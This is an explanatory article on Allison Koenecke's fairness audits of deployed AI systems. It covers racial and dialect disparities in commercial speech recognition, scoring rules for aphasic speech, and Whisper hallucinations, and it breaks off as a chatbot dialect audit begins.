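# Allison Koenecke's views on auditing deployed AI systems for fairness and harm

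## What Koenecke audits, and what her first audit found

Allison Koenecke tests commercial AI products to see whether they work equally well for different groups of people. She earned her doctorate at Stanford, worked at Microsoft Research and is now an assistant professor of information science at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City. Her best-known work is on automated speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text. Phone assistants, video captions and medical dictation depend on it.

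In *Expert Insights into Fairness Issues in Computational Social Science Research*, an interview with the German social-science institute GESIS, Koenecke (2023) listed online advertising, recommendation systems and A/B experiments (trials in which a website shows different versions to different users) among the things she audits. Speech-to-text has remained her main subject, though. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, which she co-wrote with Mei, Choi and others, turns to people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke.

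Koenecke's speech work relies largely on black-box audits, in which the auditor can send a system inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its code, training data or internal workings. The auditor of a speech recogniser sends recordings to the vendor (the company that builds and sells the system) and compares the text that comes back with a transcript made by a person, called the ground truth. An outsider can measure how well a product performs and for whom, but can only infer why. Most of the argument over Koenecke's first audit has been about such an inference.

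Koenecke told GESIS that her first paper on fairness was "directly inspired" by "Gender Shades", a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The study compared error rates by race and gender in commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face. Koenecke said she and her co-authors had thought about "porting that over" to other kinds of technology.

### The 2020 study

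*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2020. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recordings from two archives of interviews about language through the speech-to-text systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The ten authors included both linguists and computer scientists.

One archive, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, holds interviews with Black Americans who speak African American English to varying degrees. African American English is a systematic variety of English with its own pronunciation and grammar. The 2020 study uses its older name, African American Vernacular English. The archive supplied 73 speakers from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina. The other archive, Voices of California,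 supplied 42 white speakers from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County.

Koenecke and her coauthors cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee talks. They then matched Black and white snippets on the speaker's age and gender and on the snippet's length, so that differences in these could not be mistaken for racial differences. This left 2,141 snippets for each group, 19.8 hours of audio in all. Before scoring, they applied text standardization, a set of rules that makes transcripts comparable, such as deleting "um" and "uh" and changing "gonna" to "going to".

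Their measure was the word error rate (WER), the standard one in the field:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine replaced with a wrong word, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the ground truth. If a speaker says "he a pastor" and the machine writes "he is a pastor", it has added one word to the three spoken, so the WER is 0.33. A lower WER is better, and it can exceed 1 if the machine adds enough words.

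Averaged over the five systems, the WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or roughly one error for every three words and one for every five. Microsoft's system did best overall, with 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. Apple's did worst, with 0.45 and 0.23, so even Microsoft's error rate for Black speakers was higher than Apple's for white speakers. Apple's system may have done worst because it transcribed in real time, while the others seem to have processed each snippet whole.

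The gap is wider when measured by unusable transcripts. If a transcript with a WER above 0.5 is too poor to use, then 23% of the Black speakers' snippets failed, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. Black men had the highest average WER, 0.41, against 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women. That ordering may not hold generally. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), an article on users' experience of these systems, cites a later study in which women who spoke minority dialects fared worst.

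Error rates also varied by place. The median was 0.38 in Princeville, 0.31 in Washington and 0.20 in Rochester, which was close to Sacramento's 0.18 and Humboldt's 0.15. To find out why, a linguist went through 150 snippets from the three eastern sites and counted features of African American English per word. The sentence "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has five such features in thirteen words, a dialect density of 0.38. Average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, the same order as the error rates. The racial disparity in the study's title therefore looks, to a large extent, like a disparity between dialects. Black speakers who used few of the dialect's features got transcripts nearly as good as white speakers did.

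### The search for a cause

Speech recognisers of that period generally had two main parts: an acoustic model, trained on audio, that related sounds to words, and a language model, trained on text, that estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues couldn't inspect either model, so they looked for indirect evidence about each.

They began with vocabulary, since a system cannot transcribe a word outside its vocabulary. For each vendor, they collected every distinct word in its transcripts (8,852 for Google) and treated the list as a minimum estimate of the system's vocabulary. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words Black speakers said and 98.6% of those white speakers said. The results for the other four vendors were similar, so missing words could not explain the gap.

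As stand-ins for the vendors' language models, they used three public models that they thought were likely to be similar: Transformer-XL, GPT and GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of next words that have a reasonable probability under the model at each point in a sentence. (Formally, it is the exponential of the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.) All three models predicted the Black speakers' words *better* than the white speakers' words. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers.

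This is the weakest of the checks, because the average reflects both grammar and word variety and so could mask a real penalty on grammar. The paper reports that the same GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a perplexity of 305 and "he's a pastor" one of 67, so it did penalise the grammar of African American English. Koenecke and her co-authors attribute the low average partly to the Black speakers' having used fewer distinct words, 5,651 against 6,280 for the white speakers, which makes speech easier to predict.

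The last, more direct check used 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. Because the two speakers used identical words, their vocabulary and grammar could not differ.

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
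| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The gap remained, and Koenecke and her coauthors concluded that it came mainly from the acoustic models, which had trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation, rhythm and pitch. They wrote that the likely reason was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. According to Scientific American, Koenecke has also said that more diverse training data could close the gap.

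How much the phrases prove depends on whether the disparity is measured as a ratio or an absolute difference. The ratio is close to two to one, about the same as in the full sample, but the absolute difference averages about 0.10, compared with 0.16 in the full sample. The absolute difference may be smaller only because short, common phrases are easier for everyone, but identical wording may also remove a second cause of the disparity.

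### Region, recordings and grammar

Comparing the matched phrases also cannot separate the effects of dialect and region, because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged this and gave two reasons for still blaming dialect: errors rose with dialect density, and the two Californian sites had similar error rates despite being very different places. The second reason is weak, because we can't infer much from two places in California about how white speakers from North Carolina would have scored. Rochester is better evidence, because it is also in the East and its Black speakers had error rates close to the Californian ones.

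Koenecke and her coauthors hoped that someone would compare Black and white speakers from one region, and linguists at the University of Washington have done so on a small scale. For *Uneven success*, Wassink (2021) and her team ran interviews and reading tasks with people from Washington State through Microsoft's system. She counted 3.6 pronunciation-related and other coded errors per 100 words for three Black speakers and 1.6 for four white speakers. She does not list this difference among the statistically significant ones, which were between white speakers and two other groups, Yakama and Mexican American speakers. In the published version, also titled *Uneven success*, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) attributed 20% of the system's errors to pronunciation features that vary between social groups.

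Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, used recordings from the same project, with four speakers per group, to test the 2022 versions of Amazon's, Apple's, Google's and IBM's systems. Every speaker read words from a list inside a fixed sentence, and region and grammar were constant. The average WER was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's and Google's systems each had a gap of ten percentage points, and IBM's had none. A disparity that remains under these controls supports the acoustic explanation. The average gap is only about a third of the 2020 figure, but these data don't show how much of the reduction comes from removing region and how much from the task, since people use fewer dialect features when they read lists than when they chat. Scott and colleagues also attribute the disparity to particular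 vowels, but they have very few cases. In Apple's transcripts, six errors by Black speakers coincided with the vowel contrast in "cot" and "caught", against five by white speakers.

The quality of the recordings is a more serious rival to the 2020 explanation. The Princeville interviews date from 2004 and were on cassette tape, while those from the other four sites were digital. Koenecke and her co-authors disclosed this and thought it unlikely to affect their main results. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, were less sure. They ran Whisper, OpenAI's openly released speech recogniser, on the Princeville tapes and got a WER of 56%. The WER was 29% on 316 utterances by Black residents of the same town, taken from a documentary shot with professional equipment.

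That is a large effect, so the Princeville figures in the 2020 study probably overstate what dialect alone does. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people may speak more carefully for a film crew than for a linguist with a cassette recorder. Tape also can't explain the median error rate of 0.31 in Washington, DC, the source of 39 of the 73 Black speakers, because the 2020 study used digital recordings from 2016 there.

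Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested the role of noise more directly in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*. They estimated how loud the speech in each recording was relative to the background, then adjusted the error rates for it. They used Meta's Fair-Speech dataset, in which American speakers read prompts like those people give a voice assistant. After this adjustment, differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 tests, which covered Whisper-family models at several levels of numerical precision. The ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups grew by 15% on average. This measure doesn't capture echo or distortion, which old tape may well add.

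Koenecke's 2020 study had largely ruled out grammar as a cause of the racial gap in errors. In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) studied one grammatical feature of African American English, the habitual "be". "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then. They found 376 examples in over 100 hours of interviews from the corpus that Koenecke and her co-authors had used, and compared them with 2,974 ordinary uses of "be". Google's system got the habitual form right 33% of the time and the ordinary forms 72% of the time. Errors were also more common in the words on either side of a habitual "be". The words just before it had a WER of 0.55, against 0.37 for those just before an ordinary "be". The pattern held after Martin and Tang controlled for noise and speed of speech.

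The word sounds the same in both uses, so it is hard to blame the acoustic model alone. *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition* names two causes: too little African American English in the audio and too little in the text. The shortage in the audio probably matters more. Fewer than four habitual "be"s an hour cannot produce a gap of 16 errors per 100 words, and in the snippets that Koenecke and colleagues coded by hand, pronunciation features outnumbered grammatical ones by seven to one. The 2020 study was most likely right about the main cause but too quick to dismiss the lesser one.

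Developers can test the claim about training data by adding the missing speech. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that further training on African American English cut a recogniser's relative disparity by 38.9%. Using recordings of tutors, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that further training on Black speech reduced the gap but did not remove it. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper on the interview corpus, its average WER there fell from 34% to 27%, but on the Princeville film it rose from 29% to 82%. More data of the right kind helps, and a shortage of it is a plausible cause of the gap, but none of these trials closed it. The last trial suggests that a model can adapt to one set of recordings without getting better at the dialect.

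### Where the gap stands

The fullest recent comparison is another paper from the same Ohio State group, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026). It tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on about 26,000 Fair-Speech recordings in which all speakers read from the same prompts. Every model had a higher WER for Black speakers than for white speakers, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine.

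One of the nine models, Wav2Vec2, has no language model, and it too shows the gap. Five others use a large language model, trained on text, to produce the transcript, and they treated ethnic groups at least as evenly as the three Whisper models did. Both findings fit the view that the gap comes mainly from how the models process sound.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the measure used. Whisper-large-v3, the exception among the nine, had a WER of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had 8.5% and 2.8%. Qwen's error ratio is three to one, worse than the average in 2020, yet a Black speaker would still get a better transcript from Qwen than from Whisper. The paper recommends publishing each group's error rate alongside the relative gap. As these two models show, either figure alone could mislead a buyer.

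These numbers are far lower than those of 2020, but a short prompt read aloud is much easier to transcribe than an interview, so they do not show how far the gap in ordinary conversation has narrowed. General progress does not guarantee that the gap will narrow. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings and compared standard accents with the worst-served accent in each set. The difference shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight. Most of the speakers had English as a second language, so the result applies to African American English only by analogy.

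There is less evidence about the five commercial services themselves. The tests by Scott and colleagues date from 2022 and do not include Microsoft. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, lists the 2020 finding as a risk that the vendors did not disclose before or after it came to light.

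## Whose speech the data should include, and who decides what is correct

On the poster for their 2020 study, Koenecke and colleagues first responded to the gap they had found by calling for more training speech in African American English and other non-standard varieties. They also called for regular public reports on progress. In announcing the results, Stanford extended the concern to people with regional and non-native accents, whom the study had not tested.

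Koenecke has since qualified her call for more data. "Just collecting more data won't solve all problems," she said in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). She asked for a continuing effort across many types of speech, along with new model architectures, repeated testing across dialects and accents, and diverse teams. This broader approach fits the evidence better than her original call. After Li and colleagues trained Whisper on interviews in African American English, it got worse at recognizing the dialect in a film. Newer systems also don't reliably keep earlier gains. Metzger and colleagues found that error rates for minority accents sometimes rose by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation of systems to the next, though the systems came from different developers.

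### What dataset makers should record

Developers who want more varied speech first need to know what their existing datasets contain. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) proposed a form for recording this. Koenecke and Alice Xiang of Sony AI led the project. The form adds 28 questions about speech to "Datasheets for Datasets", a general template by Timnit Gebru and others.

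Makers should report the hours of speech and the number of speakers and words, broken down by type of speaker and, ideally, by combinations such as dialect and gender. They should also say how they defined each dialect, how they decided who speaks it, and whether people read aloud or talked freely. The interviewer can also affect how people speak, because many shift towards standard English with a stranger who speaks it. The archive that supplied the recordings of Black speakers for the 2020 study used interviewers who spoke African American English.

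Some of the questions concern steps that look purely technical. Background noise tends to be louder where poorer people live, so developers who discard noisy recordings may exclude poorer speakers. Transcribers may not know the dialect they are transcribing. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite one study that traced more than 15% of recognition errors to faulty human transcripts, and another that found systematic mistakes in transcripts of African American English. If the reference transcript is wrong, a system that transcribes the speech correctly is marked as making an error.

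The group reviewed 220 speech datasets and found that fewer than 10% were balanced by gender and age. They do not demand that every dataset be balanced, because that would penalise researchers who collect scarce speech from small communities. They also cannot make anyone fill in the form. They describe it as an aid to ethical decisions that people still have to make themselves.

### The aphasia audit

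The form includes a question about transcription rules, such as whether to write down "um". In their 2026 audit, Mei and colleagues showed how much can depend on such rules. They took recordings from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews in which people retell stories and describe pictures. Their sample had 4,342 segments from 321 speakers with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 control speakers without it. They transcribed these with systems from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (Whisper) and Rev AI, using the versions available in October 2023.

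All six services did worse on aphasic speech. When the auditors pooled all the words in each group, the WER ranged from 0.12 to 0.17 for speakers with aphasia and from 0.06 to 0.09 for controls. Rev AI did best and Microsoft worst.

Two of the auditors' decisions probably made the services look better than they are. First, they replaced Google's and Microsoft's default models, which had word error rates of 0.57 and 0.79, with other models from the same companies. They switched because Google's default often returned nothing and Microsoft's stopped at long pauses, which are common in aphasia, but a customer who kept the defaults would have had those poor results. Second, the auditors dropped segments containing words that ordinary spelling cannot represent, although such words are a symptom of some kinds of aphasia.

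However, the difference between the groups shrank to between one and five percentage points when the auditors compared 1,224 segments from each group, matched for age, gender, race, education, background noise and word count. They call the findings consistent, and the difference remained statistically significant for every service. Matching on word count may explain much of the reduction. Speakers with aphasia averaged 27 words per segment and controls 100, so matching favours people with milder aphasia, who can say more. It kept 34% of the segments from speakers with anomic aphasia, a mild form, but only 21% of those from speakers with Broca's aphasia, a more severe one.

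### One recording, several correct transcripts

One speaker in the archive said "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um" and went on "ball they were having a ball". Suppose that a service returns "He wanted to, they were having a ball". Compared with a verbatim ground truth, it has left out seven of 15 words:

WER = 7/15 = 0.47

If the ground truth leaves out fillers, word fragments and repetitions, it has eight words, and the same output scores 0/8, a perfect result. Other defensible rules give scores in between. Removing only "um" gives 6/14, or 0.43. Removing the fragments as well gives 4/12, or 0.33, and also removing the repeated "he" gives 3/11, or 0.27.

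Verbatim scoring therefore counts words removed to tidy a transcript as errors, just like misheard words. Most of the services removed fillers by default, but Amazon's kept them, and Whisper sometimes removed repetitions too. In a test of synthetic aphasic speech, *AphaVoice* (2026) reports that 43–49% of a recogniser's errors were deletions, which it links to omitted fillers and to the broken grammar of aphasia.

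Mei and colleagues scored every service under five rules. The table shows the results under three of them for speakers with aphasia. These figures are averages over segments, so a four-word answer counts as much as a long story. This makes them higher than the pooled figures.

| Service | Verbatim | Fillers removed | Fully cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Google | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
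| Whisper | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Amazon | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AssemblyAI | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Microsoft | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The paper's tables do not support its example of a reversal, in which Whisper is ahead after minimal cleaning and Amazon is ahead after extensive cleaning. In the tables, Whisper was ahead on both verbatim and fully cleaned text, and Amazon was significantly ahead only when the auditors removed fillers and nothing else. The differences were only one or two percentage points.

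Rev AI's rank changed far more, from last on verbatim text to first on cleaned text. Missing fillers can hardly explain all of that change, because Rev AI's WER also fell from 0.42 to 0.10 for control speakers, who don't have aphasia. For fillers alone to cause that drop, they would have to make up about a third of these speakers' words. The verbatim scores probably include other mismatches, perhaps in punctuation or capital letters.

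After the auditors removed fillers, Rev AI stayed first and Google second under every further rule, and only the lower places changed. Cleaning can therefore alter a ranking, as Koenecke and her co-authors argue, but in this audit it would not have changed which service a buyer should choose for cleaned transcripts. It matters more for the size of the score, since AssemblyAI's WER fell by six percentage points between the two cleaned versions, although Koenecke and her co-authors write that averages stayed within two points of each other.

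### Who should choose the rule

Koenecke and her co-authors think that the people being transcribed should decide which transcript is correct. They cite the disability movement's principle "nothing about us without us", and treat the transcript that speakers with aphasia prefer as the ground truth for everyday use.

To find out what that was, they surveyed seven members of an aphasia group at Boston University. Six answered the question about transcripts, and all six chose the most heavily cleaned version because it came closest to what they had meant to say. The respondents also wanted users to have a choice. Some who were still in speech therapy were interested in a less cleaned version that would let them follow their progress.

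A clinician may need the verbatim text for a similar reason. Fragments and repetitions are symptoms that help doctors diagnose aphasia and therapists see whether a patient is improving, and a transcript that omits them loses that evidence. In *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, an earlier version of the audit, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2025) also wrote that even in casual talk a repeated word may be there for emphasis.

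Six people cannot represent everyone with aphasia, especially since those with the most severe forms are the least able to answer a survey. The authors acknowledge that the sample is small and are running a larger interview study. The survey answers still show that there are reasonable alternatives to the usual rule, though showing which one most people want would take far more evidence.

Another limitation of the scoring method is that it measures whether a service recognised the words that remain after cleaning, not whether users get the kind of transcript they asked for. The auditors describe applying each rule to both the ground truth and the machine's transcript. A service that printed all 15 words of the sample sentence, stutters included, would then also score 0/8, even though all six respondents would have preferred the tidy version.

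Dialect and aphasia call for different transcription rules. The 2020 study counted it as an error when a machine turned "he a pastor" into "he is a pastor", because the first is correct in African American English. For aphasia, the preferred transcript departs from the speaker's actual words to recover the intended ones. Both choices respect the speaker, but a single rule that "repaired" grammar might help people with aphasia while erasing the dialect of African American English speakers. Mei and colleagues leave open whether the usual conventions suit every speech community, and their survey did not cover dialect.

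### Smaller groups

WER varies widely among speakers with aphasia, which a single average for the group doesn't show. People with fluent aphasia speak in sentences but use wrong or invented words, while those with non-fluent aphasia struggle to produce words and speak in short phrases. Across the six services, the average WER was 0.07 for controls, 0.13 for fluent aphasia and 0.21 for non-fluent aphasia. It reached 0.31 for global aphasia, the most severe type.

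The best service can also depend on the type of aphasia. Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, so a hospital that treats severe strokes might choose badly if it relied on the overall ranking.

Silence also contributes to the gap. Recordings of people with aphasia were silent for 30% of their length on average, against 18% for controls. In the auditors' regression, which estimates each factor's effect with the others held constant, each extra percentage point of silence added about 0.002 to the WER. The difference in silence would add roughly 0.03, on top of 0.066 for aphasia itself. An audit that leaves out people who pause a lot will miss this effect.

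But finer groups contain fewer people. Only 12 speakers had global aphasia, so Whisper's last place for that group is weak evidence. The sample included 38 African American speakers, only four of whom were controls. The main regression estimated that their word error rate (WER) was 0.05 higher than that of white speakers. In a second model, which allowed for differences between individual speakers and segments, the estimate fell to 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for aphasia held up in both models.

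Reporting results for small groups also threatens privacy. The audit's breakdown by race and type of aphasia includes only one Asian speaker with each type, fluent and non-fluent, so each of those results describes a single person. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues warn that health details can seriously harm speakers if they are stored badly or released without consent. They recommend that makers ask for consent to publish such details and remove identifying information from both the audio and the transcript. Yet in the same form they also ask for counts by combinations of traits, which make people easier to identify. Mei and colleagues say that auditors must balance privacy with detailed breakdowns but give no minimum group size, which would be a simple place to start.

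### Errors that a word count misses

WER gives every word the same weight. If the ground truth is "the metrics", the transcripts "metrics" and "the mets" each get one of the two words wrong and score 0.5, although only the first keeps the meaning.

In the 2022 paper *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore*, speech therapists rated transcription errors by how much they changed the meaning. One system dropped "please" from "Come right back please", and the therapists rated the error harmless. Another turned "I have a headache" into "I have a head", and they rated it serious. The WER is 0.25 in both cases. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, gave the first 0.86 and the second 0.69, where higher is better.

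Not every alternative measures meaning, however. Mei and colleagues recommend Word Information Lost (WIL) for this purpose. With H as the number of correct words, N as the length of the ground truth and M as the length of the machine's transcript, it is:

WIL = 1 − (H/N) × (H/M)

The formula penalises a wrong word more than a missing one, but it doesn't measure how much of the meaning is kept. It gives 0.5 for "metrics" and 0.75 for "the mets", which looks right, but it also gives 0.5 for "the", which keeps none of the meaning.

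The auditors calculated nine metrics besides WER, and the control group did better on all of them. On seven of the nine, Rev AI did best for aphasic speech, followed by Google and Whisper, similar to the ranking by WER. The main exception was Relative Information Lost, a statistical measure of how well the transcribed words predict the spoken ones, on which Whisper came last. Most of the extra metrics therefore added little to the ranking of these services. Using several metrics is more useful for catching particular kinds of error, above all hallucinations, which are phrases that nobody said.

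Some harms do not appear in transcripts. *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition* (2026), a University of Washington dissertation, describes speakers of minority dialects who switch dialect or over-pronounce their words so that a machine will understand them. If this works, the WER is low, and an auditor would record a success.

### The case for a fixed leaderboard

Koenecke and her co-authors want auditors to report several cleaning rules and metrics. The strongest objection is that this leaves more room to pick a flattering score. Five rules, two ways of averaging and ten metrics allow up to 100 scores for each service, before anyone divides the speakers into groups. Mei and colleagues themselves worry that vendors cherry-pick their results, and having more scores to choose from would make that easier unless vendors had to publish every score.

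A leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score, avoids this by fixing the test in advance. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one for speech recognition, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face. By March 2026 it covered 86 systems and 12 datasets. The organisers apply the same cleaning rule to all systems, make the code public, and check submitted test scripts on their own machines before adding a model. Outsiders can reuse the setup, as *Position* (2026) did to evaluate 39 models.

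A fixed test also takes much less work because it can be rerun automatically, and it makes any loss of accuracy easy to see. The aphasia auditors had to check a sample of 3,425 files by hand, mainly for stray interviewer speech. Few groups could repeat that for 86 systems every time a vendor released an update.

But a leaderboard protects only the speech it includes. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of 61 evaluations in the technical reports for prominent speech models accounted for varied accents at all. The Open ASR Leaderboard includes the archive of African American interviews from the 2020 study, but only in its ranking for long recordings, where the result is averaged with those for TED talks and company earnings calls. Users can sort by that archive alone, but they cannot see a racial gap because the ranking has no matched white speakers.

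The fixed cleaning rule also has a drawback. It removes fillers, so CrisperWhisper, a model built to transcribe them faithfully, scores no better for doing so. Srivastav and colleagues say their rule closely follows Whisper's. According to Mei and colleagues, Whisper's cleaning package was based on the steps in Koenecke's 2020 study. If so, a choice made for one audit has become close to an industry default. Koenecke and her co-authors now consider that choice too narrow, though they still used the Whisper package for most of their own cleaning, with extra steps before and after it.

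The two approaches can be combined. Srivastav and colleagues rank systems by average WER, but they note that earlier benchmarks commonly found a single metric inadequate. A leaderboard could add a separate column for aphasic speech and score it twice, once against a verbatim transcript and once against a fully cleaned one. The organisers would fix both scoring rules in advance and publish both results, so vendors could not choose between them.

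## What testing from outside can and cannot show

A transcript can have a low word error rate (WER) and still contain a hallucination, a phrase or sentence that nobody said. If a service transcribes 100 words perfectly and then adds "Thank you for watching!", its WER is only 0.04. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often OpenAI's Whisper produced hallucinations. Their figures describe Whisper as it was in April and May 2023.

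### Two runs of the same recordings

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, the archive that Mei and colleagues also used for their 2026 audit. The auditors cut nearly 40 hours of interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from control speakers. They ran every segment through Whisper twice, with its randomness setting at the minimum.

The auditors ran each segment through Whisper twice, because text it makes up often changes from one run to the next, whereas text it has recognised stays much the same. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second added instructions for dipping something in egg wash. A program flagged segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the ground truth, and the auditors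 checked these by hand.

They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The two runs produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations, or 1.2% of all transcripts, so 125 segments must have had hallucinations in both runs and 62 in only one. If each sentence independently carried a 1.2% risk, a conversation of 100 sentences would have a 70% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

The auditors judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. They used three classes of harm, and a transcript could belong to more than one.

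| Class of harm | Share | The speaker described | Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes | 19% | A boy taking an umbrella | "so he killed a number of people" |
| Made-up names, relationships or illnesses | 13% | A rescuer on the way | A worker who "sustained critical shock" |
| False authority, such as a video presenter's phrases or web links | 8% | Cinderella dancing with the prince | "Thank you for watching!" |

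These are judgements about the text. The auditors did not check what effect any transcript had in a clinic or courtroom, and some of their examples are mild. For instance, Whisper added "That's my daughter" to a story about a cat in a tree, which they classed as a made-up relationship.

The true rate was probably higher than 1.4%. The program looked for differences between two transcripts, so it missed any words Whisper made up identically in both runs. Koenecke and colleagues also left out passages in other languages, because checking whether the speaker had switched languages would have taken too much work. This may have excluded many hallucinations, since Mei and colleagues counted such passages and found them in 35 of the 56 files with hallucinations.

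Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from controls, a statistically significant difference. The difference remained (1.8% against 1.2%) when the auditors compared speakers of similar age, gender, race and education.

### Pauses and other possible causes

Koenecke and her co-authors offer two explanations as hypotheses. Whisper may rely too heavily on the kind of language modelling behind ChatGPT, which continues a text with whatever is likely to come next. Long pauses may then trigger this by giving the system background noise instead of speech.

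Segments from speakers with aphasia contained no speech for an average of 41% of their length, compared with 15% for controls. In the auditors' regression, a difference of that size raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%.

Other results in the same paper make pauses look less important. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with hallucinations were only slightly more silent than those without (42.4% against 40.6%). The auditors also compared segments with similar shares of silence and similar speaking speeds. If pauses explained the gap between the groups, it should have shrunk, but it grew to about 2% against 0.6%, so something else about aphasic speech must contribute. (The paper prints these figures as 0.02% and 0.006%, which must be proportions, since 0.02% of the 2,352 segments would be less than one.)

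Outsiders can also test a possible cause by editing the recordings. In February 2024, Mei and colleagues altered 241 recordings in seven ways each and ran the originals and altered versions, 1,928 in all, through Whisper. They found 150 hallucinations, a rate of 7.8%. Adding loud noise throughout a recording and cutting the speaker off mid-sentence both increased hallucinations significantly. Adding ten seconds of silence at the start did not, but silence before someone speaks may not have the same effect as a pause between words. After a cut, Whisper often added a word or two that seemed to fill in the missing speech, which fits the language-model hypothesis.

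This experiment identifies triggers without access to Whisper's internal workings, but it cannot show how those triggers lead to made-up text.

The evidence about training data is even weaker. Koenecke and colleagues explain phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" by citing reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Those reports don't show what Whisper itself was trained on.

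### Rival products and later versions

The auditors also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. They found no comparable hallucinations and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, and another product might fail on different ones. When there are no cases in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 187 segments that is 1.6%, which is higher than Whisper's own rate.

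Finding no failures in five companies' products is stronger evidence than finding none in one, but a random sample would have been a fairer test. The auditors ran all 13,140 segments through Google's older service but report the comparison only for the 187 segments. The 2026 audit also found hallucinations only in Whisper. It spot-checked the other services, so its result makes the conclusion more likely but doesn't settle it.

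In December 2023 the auditors ran the 187 segments through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. They think the likely reason was an update to Whisper in late November. Chance would explain some of the drop, since 62 segments had produced hallucinations in only one of the two earlier runs, but it could hardly explain all of it.

The auditors also drew 250 segments at random and found one new hallucination. One case in 250 is consistent with a rate from almost zero to about 2%. The December tests show that most of the known failures no longer occurred, but they cannot establish a new overall rate.

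*Careless Whisper* appeared at a conference in June 2024, half a year after that change. The delay was longer for Mei and colleagues, who published the October 2023 output of six services in June 2026. By then Google had released two successors to the model they tested.

The auditors found 56 hallucinations, equal to 0.9% of Whisper's transcripts. Of these, 53 were in transcripts of speakers with aphasia, which is 1.2% of that group's segments, compared with 0.2% for controls. This gap is much wider than the one in the 2024 study, but the method may have exaggerated it. The auditors checked by hand only the 1,198 files with the worst scores on automatic measures. A made-up sentence of ten words adds 0.37 to the word error rate of a 27-word segment, the average length for speakers with aphasia, but only 0.10 to that of a 100-word segment, the average for controls. A hallucination in a long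 and otherwise accurate transcript could therefore easily have been missed.

### Controlling what goes in

People in an archive differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused an error. Auditors who write their own inputs can avoid this problem. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) did so with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They needed only query access, the ability to type questions into Amazon's phone app and read the answers.

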